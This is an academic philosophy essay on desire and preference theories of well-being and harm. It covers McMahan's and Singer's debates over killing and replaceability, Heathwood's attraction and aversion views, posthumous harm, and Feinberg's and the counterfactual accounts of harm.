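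### Whether death frustrates desires or removes them

Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist once we are dead. McMahan considers a version of this argument about desires. In this version, killing someone who wants to finish her book removes the desire along with her, and a desire that no longer exists cannot go unsatisfied.

McMahan rejects the reply that people with categorical desires also want to keep those desires, because death removes the desire to keep a desire as well. His own reply starts with people who survive losing a desire. If a drug took away a novelist's wish to finish her novel and left her otherwise content, she would have no frustrated wish, but we would not think the drug had done as well for her as finishing the novel. With an itch, it's enough that the desire is not frustrated, but with a categorical desire, it matters that the person gets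 what she wanted. So removing a categorical desire can be bad in much the same way as frustrating it. McMahan then argues that removing it should be equally bad when the person disappears too, because on a preference theory an unsatisfied desire is bad whether or not anyone is aware of it.

An Epicurean can still object to the last step, because the drugged novelist still exists to have a worse life and the dead one does not. McMahan grants that his opponent may return to the older argument that death can't be bad for someone who no longer exists, which he answers elsewhere. His reply does show that appealing to missing desires doesn't strengthen the Epicurean's case, since anyone who thinks death can be bad for a person who no longer exists has no further reason to worry that her desires no longer exist either.

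The desire-based account also has trouble with desires that would never have been satisfied, since death cannot prevent their satisfaction. Suzanne Uniacke made this point against Singer in 2002, in a passage that appears in the notes to Zuolo's *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (2016). She argued that if a strong preference was going to be frustrated anyway, extinguishing it destroys no future value and prevents something bad. A man who has staked everything on a business that is about to fail would then lose less by being killed, and his death would prevent a disappointment. Singer can answer that the man also wanted to live, and would have lived. But that answer depends on the general desire to live, which McMahan thinks contributes only a little.

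### Victims who do not yet want to live, or do not want to now

A newborn baby wants to be fed and held, but it cannot want anything to happen tomorrow. Singer's argument therefore implies that killing a day-old infant thwarts no desire for the future, any more than killing a snail does. McMahan finds this hard to believe, and he points out a stranger consequence of the desire-based account. A waking infant may have one or two desires that death would cut off, while a sleeping one presumably has none, so death might be bad for the baby only when it is awake. A dog may also have more desires about its future than a baby does, in which case the account implies that the dog's death is the greater misfortune.

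Singer accepted that killing an infant is not wrong for the same reason as killing an adult. He became less confident about where to draw the line among animals. By 2011 he accepted that the ability to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and cited research that seemed to show scrub jays anticipating it. He thought that painlessly killing a being that anticipates the future only dimly was wrong, but less seriously so. He still doubted that a being without any desires about the future has an interest in continuing to live. If it has one, he argued, so does a merely possible being that would enjoy its life if we created it. McMahan replies by citing Singer's own 1979 statement that a conscious being has an interest in having as much pleasure as possible. A dog cannot have more pleasure unless it stays alive, so it seems to have an interest in staying alive too.

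Adults also have times when they do not want to live. In *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), Don Marquis objected that it is seriously wrong to kill people who are asleep, unconscious or suicidal, although none of them feels a desire to live at the time. A severely depressed woman may sincerely want to die in March and be glad to be alive in June. Marquis also thought that desire accounts reverse the order of explanation, because people want to live on account of the things worth having in life. If the desire came first, we could make an early death harmless by getting the victim to stop wanting to live, which he thought absurd. He argued instead that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that most fetuses have such a future too.

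David Boonin defended a desire-based view against Marquis in *A Defense of Abortion* (2003). He distinguished *occurrent* desires, which a person is conscious of at the moment, from *dispositional* ones, which a person still has while thinking about something else. A sleeping woman still wants to live, just as she still believes that Paris is in France. For the depressed woman, Boonin appealed to *ideal* desires, the desires someone would have after correcting for false beliefs and other distortions. Her depression distorts her view of her future, and without that distortion she would want to live. An early fetus has no desires of any kind, so there is nothing to correct. An infant has a few, and because it needs a future to satisfy them, its ideal desires would include staying alive.

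Boonin's reply works well for sleepers. For people with depression, it relies on replacing the preferences they have with the ones they would have if informed, which is how Malette's informed preference threatened to replace the one written on her card in the transfusion case. Someone has to decide whether a refusal reflects the person's own values or a distortion, and a killer or rescuer may decide wrongly. The infant is a harder case because a piglet also has desires that it can satisfy only by staying alive, so idealising desires does not by itself explain why killing the infant is worse. Boonin can point to the richer future that the infant would have, but he would then be relying on Marquis's account of why killing is wrong.

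McMahan asked in 1992 whether the desires people would have under ideal conditions could account for goods they don't yet want. His examples suggest that they can't always do so. Some people agree to have a child only to please a partner, then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything they had cared about before. Even if they had known this in advance and thought about it at length, they might still have felt indifferent. A teenager may be hostile to the life he will value at fifty. If he dies, he loses that life, and McMahan thinks this loss is a large part of what makes his death bad.

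We could say that death is also bad because it prevents people from forming and satisfying new desires. If this also applies to people who never exist, then never existing is worse than dying, since it means missing all the desires of a lifetime. The claim is more plausible if we restrict it to people who already exist, but McMahan doubts that desires then help explain why death is bad. It is simpler to say that a teenager who dies loses things he would have valued.

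McMahan still thinks desires matter. Most people think a fifteen-year-old's death is worse than a day-old baby's, although the baby loses more years of future good. To account for this, McMahan discounts each future good by how weakly the victim is connected to his later self through memory, intention, character and lasting desires. A baby has hardly any such connections to the adult it would become. Desires have several roles in this *weighted future goods account*. They help connect a person to his later self, so that later goods matter more to him now. Losing a good is worse if the person wanted it, and worse again if he had worked for it. McMahan borrows an image from the philosopher Michael Lockwood, who compared the efforts of someone who dies early to bridges that stop in mid-air. The desire to live itself also makes death slightly worse.

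### Replacing one life with another

If a farmer painlessly kills a contented hen and hatches another that will be equally contented, a hedonist who counts only total pleasure sees no loss. Singer called such animals *replaceable*. He thought that beings without self-consciousness have no desire to live, but that killing them is still bad so far as it prevents future pleasure. The value of that pleasure is impersonal, so it doesn't matter which animal has it. By 1985 he had accepted that if animals are replaceable, so are human beings at a similar mental level, including newborn infants.

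McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, examines one of Singer's arguments for this view, which rests on a pair of cases from Derek Parfit. In the first, a woman could easily cure a defect in the fetus she is carrying but does not bother, so her child has a shorter and worse life. In the second, a woman could easily conceive a different, healthier child but does not bother. Parfit thought the two women acted equally wrongly, and Singer inferred that benefits to a new individual can matter as much as benefits to an existing one. But in both of Parfit's cases, the same number of people will exist whatever the women do. Killing one animal to create another is different, because without the replacement there would be no second animal. To illustrate the difference, McMahan compares saving a twenty-year-old who will then live to eighty with creating someone who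 will live to sixty. Each choice provides sixty years of good life, but few people would say that the reasons for them are equally strong.

Singer wanted to avoid treating persons, meaning self-conscious beings who can see themselves as having a future, as replaceable. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995) describes two versions of utilitarianism that he considered using in the first edition. On the *total view*, we should increase the total good, whether by benefiting existing beings or by creating new ones. On the *prior existence view*, we count only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. Singer suggested applying the total view to merely sentient animals and the prior existence view to persons. He dropped the suggestion in 1993, hoping that preference utilitarianism alone would make persons irreplaceable. The prior existence view has a serious fault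 in any case, since it gives us no reason, apart from effects on others, to avoid creating a child who will be miserable from birth to death.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had meanwhile pointed out a problem when he reviewed the first edition. Singer allowed other people's preferences to outweigh a person's desire to live, and Hart asked why new preferences, created for the purpose, could not outweigh it too.

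Suppose Ruth wants to live, and her desire has a strength of 100. Somebody could kill her and create Clara, who would want to live just as much. Each woman, if nobody kills her, will live as long as she wants to. On the total view, a satisfied desire of strength 100 adds 100. If an unsatisfied desire adds nothing, and we leave everything else out for now, the total is 100 whether Ruth lives or is replaced with Clara. On this view, then, murdering Ruth and creating Clara is neither better nor worse than letting Ruth live.

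We could instead subtract 100 for Ruth's frustrated desire. Replacing her with Clara then gives −100 + 100 = 0, which is worse than leaving her alone. But replacing her with three people gives −100 + 300 = 200, so once again we ought to kill her. The penalty raises the number of replacements needed to justify killing Ruth, but it doesn't really protect her.

Singer responded with the *debit view of preferences*, which holds that creating a preference opens a debit in a moral ledger and satisfying it only cancels that debit. He pointed out that people do not make themselves thirsty merely because there is plenty of water to drink. If Clara gets everything she wants, her account stands at zero, the same as if she had never existed. Killing Ruth leaves a debit of 100 that creating Clara cannot cancel.

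| Choice | Total view, frustration counts 0 | Total view, frustration counts −100 | Debit view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Ruth live, create nobody | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Kill Ruth, create Clara | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Kill Ruth, create three people | 300 | 200 | −100 |

Christoph Fehige developed the same idea into a general theory, *antifrustrationism*, in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he wrote (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*). In his example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. Kate now has a new satisfied preference, but it is difficult to see what good we have done her.

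### What the debit view costs

Everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied. If Clara's are worth 5, her life adds −5 to the ledger however happy she was, and it would have been better not to create her. Lockwood had already warned in 1979 that a theory which counts only frustration makes having children wrong unless it prevents some greater frustration. Singer saw the problem and compared life to a journey, which becomes worse to cut short as the traveller makes plans and puts effort into them. *Peter Singer*, an encyclopedia article on his work, notes that this model allows for some frustrated desire while still explaining why people who have set out are not replaceable. A child who does not exist has made no plans that we could spoil. But the model gives no way to weigh a frustrated desire against a good life, which was also the difficulty with the ledger.

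The debit view may not even rule out killing Ruth. Over the next forty years she will form many new desires, and she will not satisfy them all. If killing her now creates a debit of 100 and the desires she would fail to satisfy by living add up to 120, a strict antifrustrationist would have to count her death as the better outcome, although she does not want to die and would enjoy most of those forty years. Her own desire to live would not change this result, though her friends' grief might.

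McMahan's main objection in 2025 is that the debit view fits only conditional desires, such as thirst, which is a privation that drinking ends. The desire to write a symphony is categorical, and on any preference theory of well-being, satisfying it should make the composer's life better than neutral. Babies start with conditional desires and acquire categorical ones as they grow up. If satisfying a categorical desire only returned them to neutral, satisfying preferences could at best keep a life from being bad. McMahan also quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought that lacking some of the things we want is "an indispensable part of happiness". People enjoy striving, and they need new desires to give them something to strive for.

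Kate's pill is still a good example for Fehige, but it may persuade us because she has no reason to care about the tree and its colour plays no part in her life. If a teacher leads a pupil to love the cello and the pupil becomes a happy cellist, it is much less obvious that the teacher has done her no good.

By the third edition, Singer had added a second kind of value to avoid concluding that nobody should have children. Happiness, and perhaps things such as love and knowledge, could be good regardless of anyone's preferences, so Clara's happiness might outweigh her unsatisfied desires. McMahan argues that this leaves Singer with a dilemma, because he must say how the two kinds of value compare.

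If preferences have absolute priority, no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated desire. Clara's unsatisfied desires, worth 5, would then count decisively against creating her, and the same would be true of almost every child.

Now suppose that happiness can outweigh frustrated desires, and that 50 units of happiness balance one unit of frustrated preference. If Clara will have 500 units of happiness, her happiness is worth 10, her life adds 10 − 5 = 5, and we may create her. If Ruth's remaining life would also add 5, killing her and creating people like Clara gives −100 plus 5 for each new person. With twenty-one replacements the total is 5, the same as if Ruth had lived. With twenty-two, killing her is better. Different figures would change the number of replacements needed, but some number would always be enough.

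Singer would still face the dilemma if he gave absolute priority to the desire to live and let happiness outweigh lesser desires, because many people die before they want to. If we knew that Clara would be one of them, we would have to count the frustration of her desire to live against creating her, and no amount of happiness could make up for it. The same would be true of a large share of the children anyone might have.

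In his replies to critics, Singer had partly accepted the second half of the dilemma. He said that credits can outweigh debits, and that his argument covered only replacement by somebody whose life would be equally good. He thought the argument was still enough to answer the case for rearing animals for food, but it did not show that killing one being to make room for another with a much better life could never be justified. It therefore gives Ruth little protection against being killed and replaced by someone whose life would be much better than hers.

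### McMahan's reasons for not replacing people

McMahan thinks Singer was right about some replacements. If doctors find that a fetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and of poor quality, many people believe the woman has a moral reason to end the pregnancy and conceive another child. Anyone who agrees has accepted that a human being can be replaceable. McMahan thinks the same holds, in principle, for a premature infant who is no further developed than a late fetus.

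His explanation uses interests instead of preferences. As in his 1992 account, the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how closely the person is connected psychologically to the self who will enjoy it. To show that some connection survives even when memory and character do not, he borrows a thought experiment from Williams. Over the next hour you will lose all your beliefs, memories and desires while your brain stays conscious, and then somebody will torture your body. It still seems rational to fear the torture. A fetus or newborn has little more than this continuity of consciousness to link it to its future, so its interest in living is real but weak, while an adult's is far stronger.

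McMahan believes there is also a reason to create happy people, but that satisfying an existing individual's interest matters more than producing the same benefit in someone new. Creating one happier person could therefore hardly ever justify killing Ruth. Creating a very large number still might, because McMahan concedes that a large enough sum of benefits can outweigh even a much stronger reason not to kill her. He gives this as one of his grounds for rejecting utilitarianism in every form.

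McMahan protects Ruth from being outweighed by greater numbers by adding *deontological constraints*, which limit what we may do to people even for the sake of better results. One forbids harming or killing someone who has done nothing to make herself liable to it. He does not think this constraint is absolute, so replacing a person might be permissible in principle in extreme circumstances, though he expects these never to arise. The constraints weaken as the victim's psychological capacities diminish, and there may be no constraint against killing a fetus. This lets him call infants and many animals replaceable while still giving their interests some weight.

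Ebert objects to this sort of ranking. He argues that the main reason not to kill an ordinary adult applies equally to infants, late fetuses and many animals, because all of them are conscious subjects. Evolution has produced mental abilities that come in degrees, and he thinks any line drawn through them is too arbitrary to justify so large a difference in moral status. McMahan's view also allows for degrees, so it is less vulnerable to this objection than a sharp line would be, but it gives the least developed victims the least protection. Either way, the ban on replacing Ruth no longer depends on how much she wants to live. McMahan's constraint protects her because she is a person who has not made herself liable to harm, and it would presumably protect her just as much if she lost interest in living for a month.

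McMahan also suggests a revision to Singer's view that stays closer to preferences. Singer could drop the debit view, treat satisfying a preference as a positive good, and count only the preferences of people whose existence does not depend on the choice. He could still keep a weaker, impersonal reason to create happy lives. Having children would then be unobjectionable, and killing Ruth to make room for Clara would be wrong. But without constraints, Singer would still have to accept that enough happy people, or even happy animals, could outweigh Ruth.

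### Singer's move to hedonism

Singer did not adopt the repair. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended hedonistic utilitarianism. According to a passage that Zuolo quotes, a hedonist gives no intrinsic significance to whether a being is self-aware. Self-aware beings may be capable of more pleasure, but presumably also of more misery. Killing humans is generally worse than killing animals because it tends to cause more grief to those close to the victim and more fear among people who learn of it.

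For thirty-five years Singer had seen it as a major advantage of preference utilitarianism that it could explain why persons are not replaceable. McMahan calls the book's discussion of replaceability brief and inconclusive, and argues that Singer's conversion makes no difference to what he can consistently say about it. Any utilitarian who counts the good of people yet to be created, whether that good is pleasure or satisfied preference, must accept replacement in some circumstances. Refusing to count it allows a utilitarian to reject replacement, but leaves no objection to creating miserable children. If McMahan is right, Singer's earlier theory gave Ruth no protection that his new one lacks.

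When Singer moved from preference utilitarianism to hedonism, he lost his direct objection to killing someone who wants to live, because her wish no longer counts in itself. Zuolo thinks that neither of Singer's theories can reliably rule out killing in secret. The problem is clearer for the hedonist, because de Lazari-Radek and Singer had argued in 2010 that an act can sometimes be right if it stays secret and wrong if it becomes known. They would still expect almost everyone to do better by following the ordinary rule against killing. But if a stranger painlessly kills a recluse in her sleep and nobody finds out, the hedonist can object only that she loses the pleasure she would have had, and someone else's equal pleasure would make up for that loss.

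## Which unfulfilled preferences make a person worse off

The recluse whom a stranger killed in her sleep wanted to go on living. On the simplest desire theory of well-being, which counts every desire in proportion to its strength, that desire makes her death bad for her in itself, apart from any pleasure she lost. If this theory were right, every preference violation would make its victim worse off in at least one respect. Few desire theorists accept it, because it counts too many events as good or bad for people.

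They do have a reason to keep as much of it as they can. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that whatever is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware of it. Heathwood suggests that this seems right to many people, since it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her.

### The stranger on the train

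Derek Parfit stated the best-known objection to the simple theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone meets a stranger who is believed to have a fatal disease, feels sorry for him and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without the other person ever hearing of it. The simple theory implies that the recovery makes that person's life go better, which Parfit found implausible.

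The reverse case is just as awkward for the simple theory. Suppose a nurse poisons the stranger in hospital. She has acted against what I wanted, so the theory implies that she has made my life worse as well as ending his. It also implies that she has made life worse for everyone else who ever wished him well. If he was popular, that could be thousands of people, most of whom will never know they were harmed.

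A few philosophers accept this sort of result, but most prefer to restrict the desires that count. Mark Overvold proposed in 1980 that a desire bears on a person's well-being only if the thing desired could not be the case at a time when that person did not exist. The stranger could recover whether or not I existed, so my desire for his recovery does not count. This restriction also excludes a football supporter's desire that her team win, which may matter to her as much as anything in her own life. Heathwood finds it implausible that a win does her no good merely because the match was not about her.

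Overvold's test also gives an odd result for the landlady whose lodger reads her diary. Her wish that nobody read it is about her own privacy, but it fails the test because a diary can stay unread after its owner dies. She could reword it as a wish to live her life without anyone reading her diary, which passes. But I could also reword my wish about the stranger as a wish to live in a world where he recovers, which would pass too.

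Another proposal is that a desire affects my well-being only if I know whether it was fulfilled. On this view, my desire about the stranger doesn't affect my well-being if I never learn what happened, though my life might go a little better if I later heard the good news. The supporter can also benefit from the win if she learns the score. But some people think a woman is worse off if her husband has an affair, even if she never finds out and it affects nothing else she cares about. This view also implies that the landlady loses nothing if the lodger makes sure she never finds out. A preference utilitarian who accepted the proposal could still count her wish in the moral sum, but could not then claim that the sum measures how well people's lives go.

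### Desires based on mistakes

Suppose a woman longs for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that she has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it would make her worse off. Theories that define well-being as getting what one wants usually handle such cases by counting only informed desires. This approach goes back to Henry Sidgwick, and Harsanyi applied it to Ron, who wanted the wrong medicine. If a friend takes the pie away, he violates the woman's actual preference, but on this view he does not deprive her of anything good.

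Heathwood thinks the simple theory doesn't need the remedy. Eating the pie would be good for her in itself, because she badly wants it, but bad for her overall, because the illness would frustrate many of her other desires. So the friend has done her a large favour and only a small harm, which is probably how she would see it once she had calmed down.

Appealing to informed desires also causes problems. James Griffin pointed out that he would probably like caviar if he had the education to appreciate it, but that giving it to him now would not benefit him. Railton refines the theory by asking what Griffin's informed self would want for Griffin as he is. The informed self might see no reason to give him caviar, but he might also despise the uninformed Griffin and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for Griffin, but that presupposes an account of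 what is good for Griffin, which the theory was supposed to provide.

### Being attracted to something and being disposed to choose it

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, rejects the restrictions to informed desires and to desires about oneself, and proposes a different restriction. In one of his examples, you and a friend have one slice of pizza left. You badly want it, but you claim to be full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, yet you would make the same choice again because you think it was unselfish. Since you got the outcome you most preferred, the simple theory implies that you did the best thing for yourself and that your generosity involved no sacrifice.

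Heathwood answers that "want" has two senses. In the *behavioural* sense, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, and a person's choices show how strongly she wants it. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, to want something is to find it appealing and feel some enthusiasm for it, and the desire is as strong as the appeal. You wanted your friend to have the slice in the first sense and wanted to eat it yourself in the second. Heathwood holds that only the second sense matters to well-being, so you did make a sacrifice.

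The distinction also helps explain the case of a smoker who spends a month quitting. At every moment he most prefers not to smoke, and he gets what he prefers, but he would call the month dreadful because he found cigarettes appealing throughout. In another case, which Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and so forms a desire not to be eaten by one. Measured by what she would choose or pay, this desire is one of her strongest, and it is satisfied every minute of the day, but she is no better off than if she had never overheard the remark.

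Parfit imagined a drug whose only effect is to make people want another dose each morning, and supposed that the supply was free and endless. On the simple theory, injecting someone with this drug improves his life. Heathwood thinks it doesn't benefit an addict who takes each dose without enthusiasm. But if the prospect of the drug appeals to him every morning, and it has no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that it is good for him, much as a new hobby would be.

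On this view, overriding a principled refusal may make a person better off. Suppose another Jehovah's Witness refuses blood purely from duty, though she longs to live. If a doctor transfuses her, he overrides what she most wants in the behavioural sense but gives her what appeals to her. Her well-being may rise because she gets the life she wanted, even apart from any pleasure it brings. The calculation changes if the thought of having someone else's blood in her body revolts her, as it may have revolted Georgette Malette, who was certainly distressed. But whether a doctor may override a refusal does not seem to depend on how grudgingly the patient made it. If it doesn't, the objection to overriding a refusal cannot rest entirely on the patient's well-being.

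Critics could say that Heathwood's restriction also excludes too much. Imagine a being that plays chess and tries to win, but feels no attraction to winning and does not mind losing. It may seem better off when it wins. Heathwood suspects that people who think so are picturing someone like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, who has feelings and even cries. He thinks a being with no enthusiasm for anything would get no more out of winning than the chess computer Deep Blue did. If he is right, someone could thwart all its aims without making it worse off.

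### Wishes that outlast the person

Suppose the lodger waits until the landlady has died, then reads her diary aloud in a pub. She had wanted nobody ever to read it. Defenders of *posthumous harm* think this can be bad for her. They usually rely on the principle that an event harms a person if it prevents something she wants from being the case. David Boonin, who also defended the desire-based account of killing, starts from harms that people never feel. If the lodger harms the landlady by secretly reading the diary while she is alive, the best explanation is that he frustrates her desire, and he can also do that after she dies. Some object that a dead woman cannot be worse off. Feinberg and others reply that the person harmed is the living woman who had the wish.

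Anyone who restricts the relevant desires will find posthumous harm hard to accept. An awareness requirement rules it out, and so does Overvold's test. A defender of posthumous harm needs some other test that counts a novelist's desire for lasting fame but excludes my desire for the stranger's recovery, and it is difficult to find one that isn't ad hoc.

Desires also change. In one of Heathwood's examples, a man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but comes to dread it as the day approaches. Surely it would not be good for him if his friends pushed him out of the plane to satisfy his earlier desire. To avoid this kind of problem, Hare counted only desires about the time at which the person has them, which would rule out every wish about what happens after one's death. A less drastic answer is that some desires are conditional on lasting. The man wanted to skydive only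 if he still wanted to when the time came, whereas people who leave instructions for their burial do not expect to be around to confirm them. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, argues that the problem has two relevantly different versions and that Boonin's solution deals with only one. Changing desires are a problem for the desire theory even when nobody has died. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, answers three other objections without altering the theory, but concedes that it needs some added complexity to handle unstable desires.

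Kultgen rejects posthumous harm because small harms could accumulate forever. If the landlady's life was worth 1,000, and each year after her death people break some trivial wish of hers, which lowers its value by 1, then after 1,001 years her life will not have been worth living. This is hard to believe of a woman who was happy until she died.

Denying posthumous harm also has unwelcome consequences. According to Luper (2004), in *Posthumous harm*, if the dead cannot be harmed, it is irrational to care what happens to our reputations or projects after we die, and there is a strong initial case for letting others ignore our instructions about our possessions. The second consequence follows only if we carry out the wishes of the dead mainly to benefit them. Heathwood doubts that this is obviously our main reason, and people who keep a promise to a dying friend do not usually seem to be trying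 to improve the friend's life.

### Missing what one wants and getting what one hates

Someone who fails to win a lottery is worse off than if he had won, but his life need not be going badly. In 2014 Shelly Kagan asked what makes a life go badly, rather than just lack good things. He called anything that makes a life go badly a *robust bad*. For a hedonist, pain is a robust bad, but the absence of pleasure is not.

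Desire theorists have usually held the *frustration view*, that the bad thing for you is wanting something and not getting it. Kagan doubted that this was enough, because if you don't get what you want, you miss an improvement in your life, which is only the absence of something good. *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (Heathwood 2022) defends the view by comparing two cloudy days. On the first, you do not care about the weather, and your well-being is neutral. On the second, you want sunshine. The second day seems worse for you than the first, and anything worse than neutral is bad.

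Yet Heathwood tentatively prefers the *aversion view*, that what is bad for someone is for something they are averse to to happen. People who long for sunshine generally also dislike the cloud, and the dislike may be what makes the second day bad. He imagines a very simple animal that hates a foul taste but cannot form the thought of the taste being absent, and so has no desire for it to stop. If a taste the animal likes is good for it, a taste it hates must be bad for it, so an unmet desire cannot be the only bad thing.

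Going without what one wants might still be bad in itself, in addition to minding it. Heathwood tests this with a case in which someone wants something but does not mind going without it. In his example, you are on a train and overhear a rumour of free beer. You would love one, but the rumour is false and you are not at all disappointed. Heathwood admits that at first this seems slightly worse for you than never having wanted a beer. He changes his mind after considering the label in his shirt, which he dislikes feeling against his neck. When he cannot feel it, he is no better off than someone who would not mind it. If escaping what one is averse to is not good in itself, it would be surprising if missing what one is attracted to were bad in itself. He grants that the two cases might differ and regards the question as open.

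Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, reaches the aversion view more directly by reversing Railton's idea. If things can be good for people only when they appeal to them, then things should be bad for people only when they have something against them. Kelley calls this the *dissonance constraint*. His example is Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect but lacks the ability. If Jason is at peace with this and expects to find something else worth doing, he has missed a great benefit without suffering anything bad. Most of us think his unfulfilled desire is bad for him, but we are probably imagining that he minds. In *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, Kelley applies the constraint more widely, for example against the claim that ignorance is bad for people whatever their attitude to it.

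*Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* (Pallies, 2022) compares a strong desire not to be covered in ants with a strong desire to be on television. The figures below are only illustrative, and they measure each result against not having the desire.

| Desire | Satisfied | Frustrated | No such desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 | 0 |
| To be on television | +5 | −1 | 0 |

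A theory on which the good of satisfying a desire and the bad of frustrating it depend only on the desire's strength must treat equally strong desires alike. If satisfying them is very good, people could improve their lives by learning to dread things that will never happen. If frustrating them is very bad, a few happy but unfulfilled daydreams about television would seriously harm someone. If both effects are small, being covered in ants hardly matters. Pallies concludes that we have been treating two attitudes as one: attraction, which explains why getting something is good, and aversion, which explains why getting something is bad.

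Wayne Sumner objects that wanting something is the same as being averse to its absence, which would make the frustration and aversion views identical. Kelley replies with the example of a picnicker who lives where it rains nearly every day. She would be delighted if it stayed dry but is used to rain and does not mind it. Heathwood concedes that Sumner is right about desire in the behavioural sense, because a disposition to get rid of something is also a disposition to bring about its absence. Someone might pay for a clear sky because he loves sunshine, because he hates cloud, or for both reasons, and we could not tell which from the price alone.

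### What a victim's aversion adds

"I would prefer not to be hurt" normally expresses an aversion. The man with the broken jaw had probably never taken any pleasure in having an intact one, and wanting to keep it made him no better off. The punch gave him something he hated, rather than only denying him a benefit. A job applicant who likes his present work and merely hoped for something better only misses out on a benefit when he is rejected. Someone acted against each man's preference, and we could write either preference as X ≻ Y. That ordering does not show whether the person who gets Y has missed something good or suffered something bad.

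The distinction concerns how bad an act is for someone, though, not whether the act was wrong. An applicant who dreads another year without work also gets what he is averse to when the employer picks somebody else, but the employer has not wronged him. The distinction also doesn't rule out hurting the victim of the 101 onlookers. On the aversion view, disappointing them is not bad for them, so leaving her alone gives a total of 0. But if hurting her satisfies a genuine attraction in each of them, the total for hurting her is still +1.

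So an act can both go against a person's preference and lower their well-being, but it can also do either one without the other. The nurse who poisons the stranger acts against my wishes, but on any of the usual restrictions she doesn't make me worse off. The friend who takes away the cherry pie acts against its owner's wishes and leaves her better off. A host who knew about the allergy and served her the pie anyway would give her what she wanted and make her ill.

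## What it is to harm someone and where preferences enter

Harming people can't simply mean acting against their preferences, since a friend who takes away someone's cherry pie can act against the owner's preference without harming her. Most philosophers who define harm start from well-being, and on their definitions a victim's preference matters only as far as it affects how well her life goes. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, starts from the victim's will instead.

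Liberals especially need a definition of harm because they often use harm to mark the limit of what the law may forbid. Mill held that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. By "his will", Mill meant the will of the person being restrained. The victim's preference matters here only if it helps to make something a harm. If every frustrated preference counted as a harm, a man who could not bear his neighbours' religion could ask the police to stop their services. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi call this sort of difficulty a "scope problem" in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*. A liberal has to define harm narrowly enough to protect liberties such as freedom of speech, without leaving out real harms.

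### Feinberg's two senses

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg distinguished harm as setting back a person's interests from harm as wronging a person, usually by violating a right. A person has an interest in something if he stands to gain or lose depending on how it fares. Feinberg thought that Mill's harm principle should cover only conduct that both sets back a person's interests and wrongs him. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, points out that this narrow legal notion rests on a broader theory of morally significant harm.

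A stranger who breaks a man's jaw harms him in both senses, by setting back his interests and by wronging him. An employer who hires a better candidate sets back the rejected candidate's interest in the job without wronging him. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary wrongs her, though it isn't obvious that he sets back any of her interests. A surgeon who removes a donor's kidney sets back the donor's interest in her health, but Feinberg accepted the old legal maxim that a person who consents to something is not wronged by it.

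Preferences enter this theory through interests. Feinberg thought that a settled aim in which a person has invested hope and effort can give them an interest, but that a passing want does not. A woman who has spent ten years building a shop has a stake in its survival that a passer-by who likes the window display lacks.

Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, discusses Joseph Raz's view that we cannot judge what harms people until we have judged what rights and duties they have. If Raz is right, we cannot use harm to work out what those rights and duties are. Feinberg's sense of harm as wronging explicitly depends on rights in this way. Recent philosophers have mostly tried to define harm as a bad effect. Ben Bradley, whose 2012 paper shaped much of the debate, required that a definition not presuppose that harming is wrong.

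### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

The best-known definition of this sort is the *counterfactual comparative account*. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world without the event than she is as a result of it. That world is how things would have gone if the event had not happened and as little else as possible had been different.

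Suppose the rest of the man's life would have been worth 1,000 if he had walked home unhurt, and is worth 960 after the punch. He would have been better off by 40 without the punch, so it harmed him. His preference not to be punched does not appear in this calculation, but it may have helped determine the numbers. A desire theorist will count his aversion to the pain and the aims he had to put off for a month. A hedonist will count the pain itself. An objective list theorist may count the loss of health, regardless of what the man thinks of it.

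Supporters see the definition's compatibility with any theory of well-being as an advantage. De Villiers-Botha argues in a second paper, *Harm*, that this neutrality is an illusion, because people already rely on unstated views about well-being when they judge whether someone has been harmed. That seems plausible in cases like the landlady's, where people may disagree about whether the lodger harmed her by reading the diary even though they agree about what would have happened if he hadn't read it.

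The definition also needs a qualification for acts that both help and hurt the same person. In Rabenberg (2015), *Harm*, a drug cures your paralysed left hand but paralyses your right little finger. You are much better off overall, yet Rabenberg thinks the person who gave you the drug harmed you as well as benefiting you. We can allow for this by asking whether you would have been better off *in some respect* without the drug. A kidney donor's operation may then harm her health even though it makes her life better overall.

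### The second attacker

Suppose that another man was waiting around the next corner and would have broken the victim's jaw in the same way. Without the stranger's punch, the victim's life would still have been worth 960. The difference is 960 − 960 = 0, so according to the counterfactual account the stranger did not harm him. Philosophers call this problem *preemption*, because one attack prevents another.

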